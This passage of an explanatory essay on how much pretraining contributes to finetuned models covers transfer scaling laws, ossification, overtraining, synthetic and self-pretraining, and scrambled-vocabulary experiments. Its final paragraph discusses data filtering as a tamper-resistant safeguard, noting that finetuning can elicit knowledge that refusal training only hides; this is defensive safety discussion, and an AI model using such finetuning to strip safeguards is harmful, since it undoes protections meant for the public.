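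The multiplier falls, but $D_T$ rises from 140 million to about 215 million characters. This makes it hard to read $D_T$ as an amount of Python knowledge already in the weights. A model that had already trained on 140 million characters of Python would gain no more from the next character than the random start does after the same amount. According to the formula, the pretrained model gains as much from one more character as the random start gains from about 86. So it still has a lot of Python to learn and learns it quickly, much as the pretrained grinder classifier could learn "retention" from a dozen reviews.

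If pretraining were worth the same amount of Python regardless of how much finetuning data was used, $\alpha$ would be 0. Hernandez and colleagues treat a smaller $\alpha$ as a sign that the pretraining data is closer to the task. When they replaced half the text with code in other programming languages, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096 and $k$ rose to $2.1 \times 10^5$, while $\beta$ stayed the same. With these values, pretraining in the example above is worth about 550 million characters of Python instead of 140 million.

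Stray Python in the text corpus could have produced some of this transfer. Before any finetuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as randomly initialized models trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that amount of Python to the pretraining text. If the corpus had already contained that much, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, and they conclude that most of the transfer came from text. That seems plausible, but the results would be the same if stray Python made up 0.09% of the corpus and pretraining on text made each character of Python 3.5 times as effective.

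### Larger models and longer pretraining

On a fixed amount of Python, random starts stopped improving once they reached a certain size, while pretrained models kept improving as they grew. An equation from earlier work on language models with random starts shows why this could happen:

$$L \approx \left[\left(\frac{N_C}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_C}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

$L$ is the loss, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the remaining symbols are constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, but the second depends only on the data. With 300,000 characters of Python, the loss of a model trained from random weights soon stops falling as the model grows, because the amount of data stays the same.

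For a pretrained model, Hernandez and colleagues replace $D$ with $D_T$, which grows with $N^{0.38}$. The second term then also shrinks as $N$ grows, as if larger models had received more Python. This is a sketch rather than a fitted result, because their models trained from random weights did not follow the original equation closely. It also assumes, without explanation, that larger models transfer more. Presumably larger models learned more from the same text.

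In these experiments, making the model ten times larger increased $D_T$ about as much as using a hundred times more finetuning data. A gap measured on a small dataset will therefore tend to widen as the model grows, even if the task and the pretraining corpus stay the same.

The formula has no term for the length of pretraining, so it can't predict what happens when pretraining goes on for longer. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took 15 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and finetuned each on small samples of five datasets. In total he ran 750 finetuning runs and fitted

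$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E,$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of finetuning data. ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ are again fitted exponents, but not the same ones as before.) $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because the data is partly unpredictable. As pretraining continues, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks towards zero and only $G$ is left in the brackets. Barnett calls $G$ the transfer gap. It is the part of the loss that more pretraining on the same corpus would never remove and that only finetuning data can reduce.

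The largest transfer gap, 2.57, was for a fictional encyclopedia, a set of biographies GPT-3.5 wrote for the study and set in an invented universe. A statistics textbook came next with 1.31, followed by emails from the energy company Enron with 0.60, a house cat's genome with 0.55 and recent mathematics papers with 0.17.

Pretraining leaves the most to learn about people who don't exist, as one would expect. By the fitted formula, halving what remains after unlimited pretraining would take about 280 times as much finetuning data. But the size of the gap depends on more than whether the model had seen the material. The Enron emails have a larger gap than the mathematics papers, even though only the emails were in Pythia's pretraining corpus. Barnett had expected a large gap for the cat genome, and he suggests that it came out small because the sequence has little structure a model can learn.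 A small $G$ can therefore mean either that pretraining taught the model nearly everything it could learn from the data or that the data had little learnable structure.

The finetuning samples contained only 10 to 1,100 tokens, so the formula's predictions for large datasets are extrapolations. The formula also assumes that every model reaches the same loss $E$ with unlimited finetuning data, no matter how much pretraining it had. It therefore isn't evidence that the gap between pretrained and random starts closes, which has to be tested in experiments with a lot of task data.

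### When more data closes the gap

The best-known experiments of this kind come from computer vision. For years, researchers built object detectors from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018), He, Girshick and Dollár trained the same detectors from random weights on COCO, a dataset of photographs with a box drawn around each object.

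After a typical finetuning schedule of 180,000 steps, a detector with random starting weights reached an average precision of 36.8, and a pretrained one reached 40.3. (Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector finds and outlines objects.) After 540,000 steps, the detector with random starting weights scored 41.3 and the pretrained one 41.1. The first detector only needed more training, because it had to learn to detect edges and textures that the pretrained one could already detect.

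Kaiming He and colleagues then reduced the number of training images. For the smaller sets, they chose the training settings that worked best for the pretrained network and used the same settings for the network that started from random weights.

| COCO training images | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
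| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The pretrained and random starts performed equally well with as few as 10,000 images, but the random start fell far behind with fewer. At 1,000 images, it did much worse on new images, and choosing settings specifically for it raised its score only to 5.4. Difficulty with optimisation doesn't explain this gap, because the random start eventually fitted the training images as well as the pretrained one did. Pretraining helped the network generalise from few examples.

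The number of images is only a rough measure of the amount of training data, though. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, the model with random starting weights scored 77.6 and the pretrained model 82.7, even though the former had 15,000 training images and a much longer training schedule. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect this is because a VOC image contains 2.3 labelled objects on average, compared with about 7 in COCO.

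OpenAI saw a similar result with Codex, a language model it trained on 159 gigabytes of Python for 100 billion tokens. It expected that starting from GPT-3 would help, because users would describe the program they wanted in English. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that models starting from GPT-3 converged faster but performed no better, "possibly because the fine-tuning dataset is so large".

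The formula for effective data transferred agrees surprisingly well with this. For the largest Codex model (12 billion weights) and 159 billion characters of Python, it gives a $D_T$ of about 13 billion characters. Pretraining would then be equivalent to only about 8% more data, which would be easy to miss in a final score. This applies the formula far outside the range of models and datasets it was fitted to, so the agreement may be partly luck.

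Meta found the opposite when it made a programming model out of Llama 2. *Code Llama* (2023) compares a 7-billion-weight model that started from Llama 2 with an otherwise identical one that started from random weights. Both trained on 500 billion tokens, mostly code. The model that started from Llama 2 reached the other's final loss with 240 billion fewer tokens, so pretraining roughly halved the data needed, even at this scale. The formula would have predicted a saving of a few billion tokens.

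Llama 2's pretraining data included 80 billion tokens of code, which probably accounts for some of its lead. But 80 billion tokens couldn't replace 240 billion on their own, so the rest of the pretraining must have helped too. Llama 2 was also trained on 2 trillion tokens in total, far more than the models used to derive the formula. Either difference could explain why the pretrained model kept its lead after finetuning on a large dataset in the Code Llama experiment but not in the Codex one.

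*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares training a model from random weights on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese with continued training of TinyLlama, a small model pretrained mainly on English. The model that started from random weights scored 11.7 on a collection of Portuguese tests after one pass through the data and 14.9 after a second, but it still did worse than the model that started from TinyLlama. The second pass repeated the same text, so it probably helped less than another 120 billion new tokens would have.

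When a pretrained network is still ahead at the largest amount of data tested, researchers can only estimate how much more data a randomly initialized network would need to catch up. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) makes this estimate for networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them. A network pretrained on less accurate calculations did better with 1,000 accurate data points than a randomly initialized one did with 10,000. If both trends continued, the randomly initialized network would catch up at about 720,000 points for energies and 317,000 for forces.

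### What a tie says about stored knowledge

If enough task data closes the gap between pretrained and randomly initialized models, then a model can learn from the task data whatever pretraining contributed to the score. COCO photographs contain edges and textures, so a detector can learn about them without ImageNet. And 159 gigabytes of Python evidently contain enough English, in comments and function names, for a model to learn to follow a short description of a program. In such cases pretraining only reduces the amount of task data and training time needed.

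As with French translation, though, equal results after finetuning don't show that the pretrained model lacked the knowledge beforehand. The model that started from GPT-3's weights converged faster, which suggests that it already had some of the knowledge, although easier optimisation could also explain the difference in speed.

Equal scores don't imply equal knowledge outside the test. With 100,000 reviews, the shop's random copy might label reviews as well as the pretrained copy, but it would still have no knowledge of trains or tax law, which the test doesn't measure. Effective data transferred has the same limitation, because it measures only knowledge that lowers the loss on the chosen task.

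A performance gap between the pretrained and randomly initialized models that persists as finetuning data increases is harder to interpret than one that closes. The randomly initialized model may need still more data, as in the forecast for atoms, or the task data may lack information that more of the same data would not supply, such as an arbitrary fact that appears only in the pretraining corpus.

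### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining sometimes hurt performance when there was plenty of finetuning data. In the Python experiments, the smallest models, with about a million weights, did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones once they had more than 100 million characters to train on. Some of the pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of their size could use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, as if the weights had hardened and could no longer adapt. By their measure, pretraining had reduced the effective size of the dataset, which the formula for $D_T$ can't represent because it only gives positive numbers.

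Ossification may be partly due to the training settings. Hernandez and colleagues used learning rates chosen for training on ordinary text from random weights. This is roughly the reverse of the unfairness in the BERT comparison. They tried some other rates, but only for larger models on small datasets, where ossification didn't occur. They acknowledge that better tuning might have prevented it in the small models and that large models might behave differently. They also tested only one target, Python, so other tasks might not follow the same formula.

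Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found a milder form of the same effect in over 450 training runs. They pretrained models on $D_1$ tokens of web text and then continued on $D_2$ tokens of something else, such as code or mathematics. With more pretraining, a model began the second stage with a lower loss but improved more slowly. Their formula is

$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \log D_1} + E.$$

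Taking logarithms and collecting the terms that contain $D_1$ gives

$$\log(L - E) = \log A - \alpha_2 \log D_2 - (\alpha_1 - \alpha_3 \log D_2)\log D_1.$$

The bracket measures the benefit of further pretraining, which shrinks as $D_2$ grows. The benefit disappears when $\log D_2$ reaches $\alpha_1/\alpha_3$, and beyond that point more pretraining would raise the final loss. The formula can therefore represent ossification, at least in principle, though Liew and Kato warn that it has limits at extremely large token counts. They also tried the formula that Barnett used, in which the benefit never disappears, and its prediction errors were 1.4 times as large for code and 1.9 times as large for mathematics.

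The second stage in those runs was long, typically billions of tokens. When the finetuning dataset is small, too much pretraining can also hurt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) finetuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions, although it had scored higher before finetuning. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They also compared only longer and shorter pretraining, so their results don't suggest that random weights would have been better.

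The OLMo checkpoints all came from one run, in which the learning rate changed as training went on. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and reduced the rate to zero at the end of each run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining, and so did finetuning at a fixed learning rate. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, but eventually the added fragility outweighs the improvement, and further pretraining makes the model worse after noise or finetuning.

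They also proved a version of this for a simple linear network, which learns its strongest features first. With noise of size $\gamma$ added, learning the $n$th feature changes the loss by at least $(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\sigma_n$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $\sigma_n$ is the feature's strength. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, each new feature adds more error through its sensitivity to noise than it removes.

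A lower learning rate during finetuning changes the weights less, but it may also keep the model from learning the task well. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each small model on its finetuning task, the harm disappeared on some tasks and persisted on others.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the usual practice of gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining. This leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the error more. They also finetuned four 1-billion-weight models at several learning rates and compared the results at points where the models fitted the finetuning data equally well. Models finetuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*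 (2026) changes the pretraining procedure to keep the model out of sharp regions, which reduces forgetting.

If this explanation is right, overtrained models finetune badly because of the shape of the loss around their weights, not because they know less. A finetuned score would then reflect both what the model knew and how much of that knowledge survived finetuning. Someone who compared the two OLMo-1B checkpoints only by their finetuned scores would conclude that the one pretrained on 700 billion fewer tokens knew more, although it did worse on every test before finetuning.

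## Experiments that change what the model was pretrained on

Adding finetuning data can make pretraining unnecessary, but it doesn't reveal which part of pretraining had been useful. To find out, researchers have altered the pretraining corpus. They have pretrained models on text without facts, on symbols without language, and on a normal corpus with one subject missing, and then finetuned them as usual. A convenient measure is the share of the gap that the altered pretraining recovers:

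$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{ordinary}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose the grinder shop pretrained another copy of its classifier on meaningless symbols, and this copy reached 84% after finetuning. The random copy scored 74% and the ordinary pretrained copy 93%, so pretraining on symbols would provide 10 of the 19 points gained from ordinary pretraining, or 53%. That would show that a network can gain ten points without any prior knowledge of coffee or English, but not that the ordinary copy gained its points in the same way, because different kinds of pretraining can lead to the same score.

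### Nonsense text and summaries

Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, built a corpus of meaningless text. A program generated sentences of 5 to 15 words, drawing each word independently and with equal probability from 5,000 three-letter strings such as "aaa", "baa" and "caa". It then wrote a "summary" of each document by applying three of 21 simple operations, such as copying the first sentence, copying a sentence that contains a marked keyword, or picking out the largest number. The researchers chose these operations after reading samples from real summarisation datasets.

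They pretrained a small T5 network on 100,000 of these pairs and finetuned it on four sets of real summaries. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Finetuning task | Random start | Nonsense pretraining | Ordinary T5 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail: news, 10,000 articles | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 86% |
| Rotowire: basketball reports from tables of statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 105% |
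| XSum: very short news summaries, 10,000 articles | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Rotten Tomatoes: film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 | 38% |

Pretraining on nonsense gave almost all the benefit of ordinary pretraining on the tasks in the top two rows, and little more than a third of it on the others. The summaries in the top two rows are long, with medians of 73 and 456 tokens, compared with about 30 for XSum and Rotten Tomatoes. A model can copy whole sentences from the source into a long summary but probably has to rephrase them for a short one, which takes some knowledge of the language.

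Another experiment by Krishna, Bigham and Lipton supports this reading. They applied the same 21 operations to Wikipedia text instead of nonsense. The share recovered rose to 50% on XSum and 62% on Rotten Tomatoes, but it didn't rise on the tasks with long summaries.

Most of the benefit on news seems to come from practice at copying. Another pretraining task, putting the shuffled sentences of a nonsense document back in order, led to a score of 28.6 on CNN/Daily Mail. When the network only had to output the order of the sentences as numbers, and so copied no text, the score fell to 7.2, below the score from random weights. The same change to a task with hidden words lowered the score from 34.5 to 10.2. A pointer-generator network, an older design with a built-in mechanism for copying words from the source, gained almost nothing from nonsense pretraining. It scored 29.7 on CNN/Daily Mail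 from random weights and 29.8 after the pretraining.

Copying can't explain everything. In another task, the network had to generate the second half of a nonsense document from the first half, which is impossible because the words in the two halves are unrelated. Pretraining on this task still raised the Rotowire score from 4.0 to 33.7. The network that started from random weights and scored 4.0 probably failed to train at all. If so, even fairly useless pretraining may be enough to make training work.

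### Why practice on nonsense can help

A transformer copies a word in two steps. An attention layer, which controls how much each position in the text draws on the others, must pick out the right word in the source. Later weights must then carry that word's identity to the output. With random weights, neither step works, and improving one helps little until the other improves too.

Nonsense text puts strong pressure on a network to learn both. All 5,000 words are equally likely and the preceding words don't help predict the next one, so a network that ignores the source faces an uncertainty of $\log_2 5000 \approx 12.3$ bits at every word, while one that copies correctly faces none. Intermediate strategies don't reduce the uncertainty much. In real news, a network can lower its error for a long time by learning which words are common and which ones tend to follow each other, so with only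 10,000 articles it may never learn to copy.

A network that can already copy has much less to learn from those articles, mainly which sentences to include. It has no knowledge of the news, but it has a general skill, which was one of the four possible explanations of the gap.

### Synthetic tasks and weight statistics

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, simplified the pretraining further and tested it on more kinds of finetuning task. In their Set task, the network reads a string of random tokens and writes it without repeats, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". In Identity, it only copies the string. They pretrained a T5 network of the same size on a million examples. The scores below are percentages of exactly correct answers, except for the ROUGE-1 score in the first row.

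| Finetuning task | Random start | Set | Ordinary T5 | Share, Set | Share, Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, 10,000 articles | 18.9 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 82% | 67% |
| MTOP: turning requests to a digital assistant into commands | 38.6 | 71.7 | 81.0 | 78% | 71% |
| WebQSP: turning questions into database queries | 28.2 | 72.2 | 83.1 | 80% | 76% |
| SQuAD: answering questions about a passage | 17.2 | 48.3 | 77.5 | 52% | 15% |
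| Translating Java code into C# | 57.0 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 52% | 17% |
| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 39.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 | 44% | 33% |

Set, the task of removing repeats, recovered 65% of the gap on average, and Identity recovered 46%. LIME, a more elaborate group of synthetic tasks that involves substituting symbols in formulas, recovered 67%, only slightly more than Set.

The high shares for MTOP and WebQSP probably have the same cause as those for long summaries. In both tasks the input lists the commands or database entries that the answer may contain, so the network can assemble much of the answer by copying. The two synthetic tasks, plain copying and removing repeats, differ most clearly on SQuAD. Removing repeats requires the network to check whether each token has occurred before, which plain copying does not, and a similar comparison would help it find the part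 of the passage that mentions the words in the question.

These percentages depend on how well the researchers trained the random start. On the 10,000 news articles, networks of the same size starting from random weights scored 9.9 in the nonsense study and 18.9 in the study by Wu, Li and Liang. They attribute a difference between their result for nonsense pretraining and the original result to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and the optimiser may well explain the difference between the random starts too. Their test is fairer because they chose the learning rates to suit the random start and trained it for at least 50,000 steps.

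The score for ordinary pretraining in the nonsense study is also doubtful. The original T5 had already trained on the whole CNN/Daily Mail dataset, so Wu, Li and Liang used a later version for that task. If Krishna, Bigham and Lipton used the original, as their higher score of 39.4 suggests, then pretraining on nonsense recovered more than 86% of what ordinary pretraining alone would achieve.

Wu, Li and Liang next removed even the skill. They took a network pretrained on Set, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the weights in each of its matrices, and drew new random weights with the same means and standard deviations. This keeps the typical size of the weights in each part of the network but erases their arrangement, including any routine for copying.

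The new network still recovered 39% of the gap on average. It recovered about 65% on both news summaries and MTOP, so it averaged only about 26% on the other four tasks.

Changing a single number in the random initialization gave some of the benefit of synthetic pretraining. Before each attention layer, T5 rescales the numbers that represent a token to a standard size and then multiplies them by learned values. These values normally start at 1, but after synthetic pretraining they were below 0.4 in most layers. Setting them all to 0.2 in an otherwise random network raised its score from 18.9 to 28.2 on news summaries, from 38.6 to 56.4 on MTOP and from 16.0 to 28.2 on SQuAD. The SQuAD score from a random start was slightly lower in this round of runs than in others. Scores on code translation and chemistry hardly changed.

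The way attention works suggests why such a small change could matter. An attention layer computes a score $s_j$ for each position $j$ and draws on that position in proportion to $e^{s_j}$. Each score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the rescaled numbers, so multiplying those numbers by 0.2 multiplies every score by 0.04. If two positions have scores of 10 and 0, the layer draws on the first for 99.995% of its result, and small changes to the weights barely affect this. After the rescaling, the scores are 0.4 and 0, and the split is about 60 to 40. In an untrained network, the first position's higher score arose by chance, and training can now correct it gradually.

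So part of the benefit of pretraining can come from weights of a workable size, as the optimisation explanation predicts, but this doesn't happen in every case. *Procedural Pretraining* reports a similar test on small networks that learn tasks such as looking up an item in a list. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, reduced accuracy dramatically. Perhaps T5's default starting values were a poor fit for summarisation, so better sizes helped a lot, whereas the small networks already had suitable starting values and needed the skill learned in pretraining.

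Pretraining on ordinary language still worked better than any of these substitutes. T5 networks trained on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps recovered 77% of the gap, more than LIME did after 30,000 steps. Full pretraining on English also beat the synthetic tasks on code translation and chemistry, where knowing English should help little. Natural text evidently teaches a network general skills too, perhaps more varied ones than a single artificial task can.

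### Formal languages before ordinary text

Some researchers train models on artificial data before ordinary pretraining rather than in place of it. They treat learning English or code as the finetuning task, and compare these models with ones that start on that text from random weights.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The most useful one had several types of bracket. Every opening bracket has a closing partner, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". They trained a network with a billion weights on about 30 million tokens of this language and then on web text. It reached a given loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, while a network that began the web text with random weights needed 1.63 billion. Each bracket token therefore replaced about 17 tokens of English.

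Matching brackets resembles one part of grammar, even though brackets contain no English words or facts about the world. In "the grinders that my brother bought are loud", a reader has to keep "the grinders" in mind until the verb "are", just as a bracket-matching network has to keep track of which brackets are still open.

Pretraining on random strings made the network worse at English than no pretraining, so not all earlier training helps. Strings that imitated how often single brackets, pairs and triples occur in the bracket language, but did not follow its matching rule, helped less than the bracket language itself. A language in which every string repeats itself, such as "123123", didn't lower the loss on English at all. Copying did help with summaries, however, so a skill seems to help only if the later task calls for it.

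Hu and colleagues then looked for the skill inside a smaller network. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the researchers identified the half of all heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the network had learned English, they disabled the other half. The bracket heads predicted text and judged grammar better than a random half did, so the network had reused them for English. The size of the weights alone does not easily explain this result.

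*Procedural Pretraining* extends the idea to other simple algorithms, such as sorting or removing repeats. After this preparation, networks needed 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics exercises to reach the same loss. The researchers replaced the embeddings with random ones before training on these datasets, so the networks carried over nothing about individual tokens. In smaller tests, different algorithms improved different skills. Training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a task where the network reads 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one of them. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the best artificial data for each task, which kept their frequencies but broke the rules.

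The order of training also matters. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) describes small language models that spent as little as 1% of their pretraining tokens on an artificial task with a stack, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. Their loss on ordinary text was about the same as that of models that skipped the task, but they scored up to 3.9 F1 points higher on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several pieces of information. A task with a queue, where the first item in is the first out, didn't bring the same gains.

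The benefit was much smaller when the researchers mixed the stack task into the ordinary text, and it vanished when they added the task after pretraining. Late practice should have helped at least a little if the task simply taught a skill that the questions require, so the early practice seems to have changed what the models went on to learn from text. A comparison of pretrained and random starts would count this effect as part of pretraining's advantage, although it is not a fact and not quite a ready-made skill.

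All of these models still needed text. The artificial data reduced the amount they needed by between 14% and 45%, but everything they know about the world must still come from the remaining text.

### Pretraining on the finetuning data itself

Another way to exclude outside knowledge is self-pretraining, which means pretraining only on the inputs of the finetuning set. The grinder shop would first train its network to fill in hidden words in the 1,000 training reviews, without using the labels, and then finetune it on the same reviews with the labels.

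Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested self-pretraining in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, mainly with a 14-million-weight version of ELECTRA, a relative of BERT that learns to spot replaced words. They compared a random start, self-pretraining, and the standard ELECTRA, which its developers had pretrained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. These are nine of their 14 datasets.

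| Finetuning task | Text (MB) | Random start | Self-pretraining | Standard ELECTRA | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews: topic of a news item | 27 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 131% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 43 | 82.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 104% |
| PAWS: do two sentences mean the same? | 139 | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 100% |
| Amazon: is a product review positive? | 1,427 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 106% |
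| MNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 65 | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 77% |
| SQuAD: answering questions about a passage (F1) | 19 | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 78% |
| CoNLL-2012: finding names in text (F1) | 6.4 | 54.5 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 75% |
| SWAG: choosing a plausible continuation | 22 | 27.6 | 60.6 | 73.8 | 71% |
| HellaSwag: a harder version of SWAG | 30 | 29.3 | 39.1 | 42.9 | 72% |

The share averaged 104% over the ten classification datasets, so an outside corpus added nothing on these tasks. It was lower, but still above 70%, for finding names, answering questions and choosing continuations. With RoBERTa, a larger network of 110 million weights, the share fell to about 40% for finding names and for SWAG.

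These percentages can mislead when ordinary pretraining adds little to a random start. On AGNews, 131% corresponds to a lead of 0.6 points over standard ELECTRA. On a set of tweets, RoBERTa recovered 338% because ordinary pretraining had added only 3.5 points to the random start and self-pretraining added 11.9.

Krishna, Garg and colleagues infer that much of the benefit comes from the pretraining objective, predicting parts of the text, rather than from knowledge transferred from a huge corpus, though they add that their results don't rule out such transfer. The randomly initialized network is trained on the same reviews as the self-pretrained one, but it learns only from their labels, which carry very little information. Filling in hidden words makes a network learn from the wording as well, so it can learn that "sturdy" and "well made" appear in similar places long before it is trained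 on any labels.

Self-pretraining therefore shows that the finetuning inputs often contain enough of the necessary knowledge, and that training on labels alone fails to extract it. It doesn't show that knowledge is unnecessary, because the inputs can include plenty of English text. The Amazon set alone has 1.4 gigabytes of reviews.

Much of what a network learns this way is useful beyond the dataset it was pretrained on. A network pretrained only on questions and answers from a Yahoo forum scored 79.5 on GLUE, the collection of language tasks from the earlier comparisons, while standard ELECTRA scored 79.4 and a network with random starting weights scored 53.2. Even pretraining on AGNews, which is 27 megabytes, raised the score to 74.3. The researchers also split four datasets into halves, pretrained on one half, and finetuned on either the same half or the other. Using the same half for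 both brought no consistent advantage, so the network hadn't merely memorised the finetuning examples during pretraining.

Networks with equal scores still differed in which examples they got right. When one network had self-pretraining and the other had standard pretraining, exactly one of them was right on about 15% of the MNLI test examples. The figure was about 7% for two finetuned copies with the same pretraining. The network had therefore learned something different from the outside corpus, even where its score was no higher.

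*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) applied self-pretraining to Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long inputs used to compare architectures. Transformers had a reputation for doing badly on it, but researchers usually trained them from random weights. Self-pretraining raised a transformer's average accuracy over six tasks from 74.3% to 86.2%, about the same as S4, an architecture designed for long sequences. The randomly initialized models had trained until they stopped improving, and self-pretraining kept its lead when both had the same amount of computation. The study didn't include an ordinary pretrained version of the same transformer, so we can't calculate what share of ordinary pretraining's benefit self-pretraining provides.

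One of the tasks, ListOps, consists of nested calculations on lists of random digits, such as finding the maximum of several numbers and the median of another list. Because the digits are random, a network can rarely guess a hidden one, yet self-pretraining raised accuracy from 47.9% to 61.5%. The network can learn little from such inputs except how the nested lists are built.

Amos and colleagues also finetuned a 70-million-weight Pythia model from random weights and from its usual text-pretrained weights, feeding it single characters or pixels instead of its usual tokens. Pretraining on text raised accuracy from 69.3% to 83.4% on film reviews, and from 52.6% to 67.4% on classifying small photographs that the model received one pixel at a time. Facts about cats or lorries in the text could hardly help a model that receives only a sequence of grey values, so the gain on photographs must come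 from general skill or easier optimisation. On ListOps, text pretraining added only 1.9 points.

### English with its words swapped

Researchers can also keep the pretraining corpus the same and make the model's knowledge of words useless. Wu, Liu and Potts (2021), in *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, did this by replacing every word in a dataset with another word from it. "The worst titles in recent cinematic history" became "kitsch theatrically tranquil andys loaf shorty lauper". Each word had the same replacement throughout the training and test data, so a network could in principle learn the new vocabulary from the finetuning examples.

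BERT was finetuned on six tasks, once in normal English and once in the scrambled version. The scrambled scores here are for swaps between words of similar frequency. Completely random swaps lowered the scores by another one to five points. All scores are accuracy or F1, in percent.

| Task | BERT, normal English | BERT, scrambled | Clear benefit from pretraining on scrambled text? |
|---|---|---|---|
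| SST-3: positive, negative or neutral? | 71 | 65 | yes |
| SNLI: does one sentence imply another? | 91 | 84 | yes |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 91 | 82 | yes |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 86 | 82 | yes |
| Labelling each word's part of speech | 97 | 86 | hardly any |
| Labelling names of people, places and organisations | 95 | 74 | hardly any |

The last column comes from a comparison with BERT networks that started from random weights and trained on the same scrambled text. On the four classification tasks, the pretrained networks did better at every depth tested, and deeper networks gained more from pretraining. On the two labelling tasks, BERT with random starting weights did about as well as pretrained BERT.

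Labelling depends heavily on knowledge of individual words. A network trained on thousands of uses of "grinder" has learned that it is a noun, but this knowledge is useless or harmful when the word replaces "quickly". The pretrained BERT then has to learn the vocabulary again, from the same examples as the random one. In normal English, BERT scored 11 points higher on parts of speech and 21 points higher on names. These differences are a fair estimate of how much its knowledge of real words helps on these tasks.

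In SNLI, QNLI and MRPC, each example has two sentences, and it often matters whether a word from one recurs in the other. Swapping preserves these repetitions because both occurrences get the same replacement. A network that is good at comparing tokens therefore keeps its advantage even if it has no information about what they mean. SST-3 examples have only one sentence, so pretraining must help there in some other way.

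The swaps might have preserved some meaning by accident, for example by replacing "good" with "great". Wu, Liu and Potts checked this with a classifier that only counts words. Its performance fell sharply when they applied it to scrambled sentences, so the swaps had destroyed the link between words and labels.

Finetuning contributed a lot here. With BERT's weights frozen and only the new output layer trained, scores on scrambled text dropped significantly on most of the classification tasks. Pretraining had not taught BERT what the swapped words meant, so it had to learn the entire vocabulary during finetuning, as the grinder classifier had to learn the single word "retention". Pretraining gave a clear advantage even though finetuning taught the model a great deal, so the third step of the usual inference fails in this case.

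### Removing one subject from the corpus

The experiments so far removed nearly all relevant content and kept some general preparation. The opposite experiment removes only the documents about one subject. Developers pretrain one model on the filtered corpus and another on the full corpus, then finetune both on that subject.

This comparison avoids a weakness of the random start because both models can already process English, copy and compare, and both have weights of a workable size. These advantages therefore largely cancel out. If the filtered model catches up after a small amount of finetuning, it needed little from pretraining beyond general skill. If it remains behind, the other model must have gained something from the removed documents that finetuning is slow to replace.

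*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies filtering to open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, and concludes that filtering their pretraining data gives them safeguards that resist tampering. This fits the distinction between elicitation and teaching. If a developer only trains a finished model to refuse questions about a dangerous subject, the knowledge is still in the weights, and a little finetuning may elicit it. Someone tampering with a model that never read about the subject has to teach it the knowledge as well as train it to answer.

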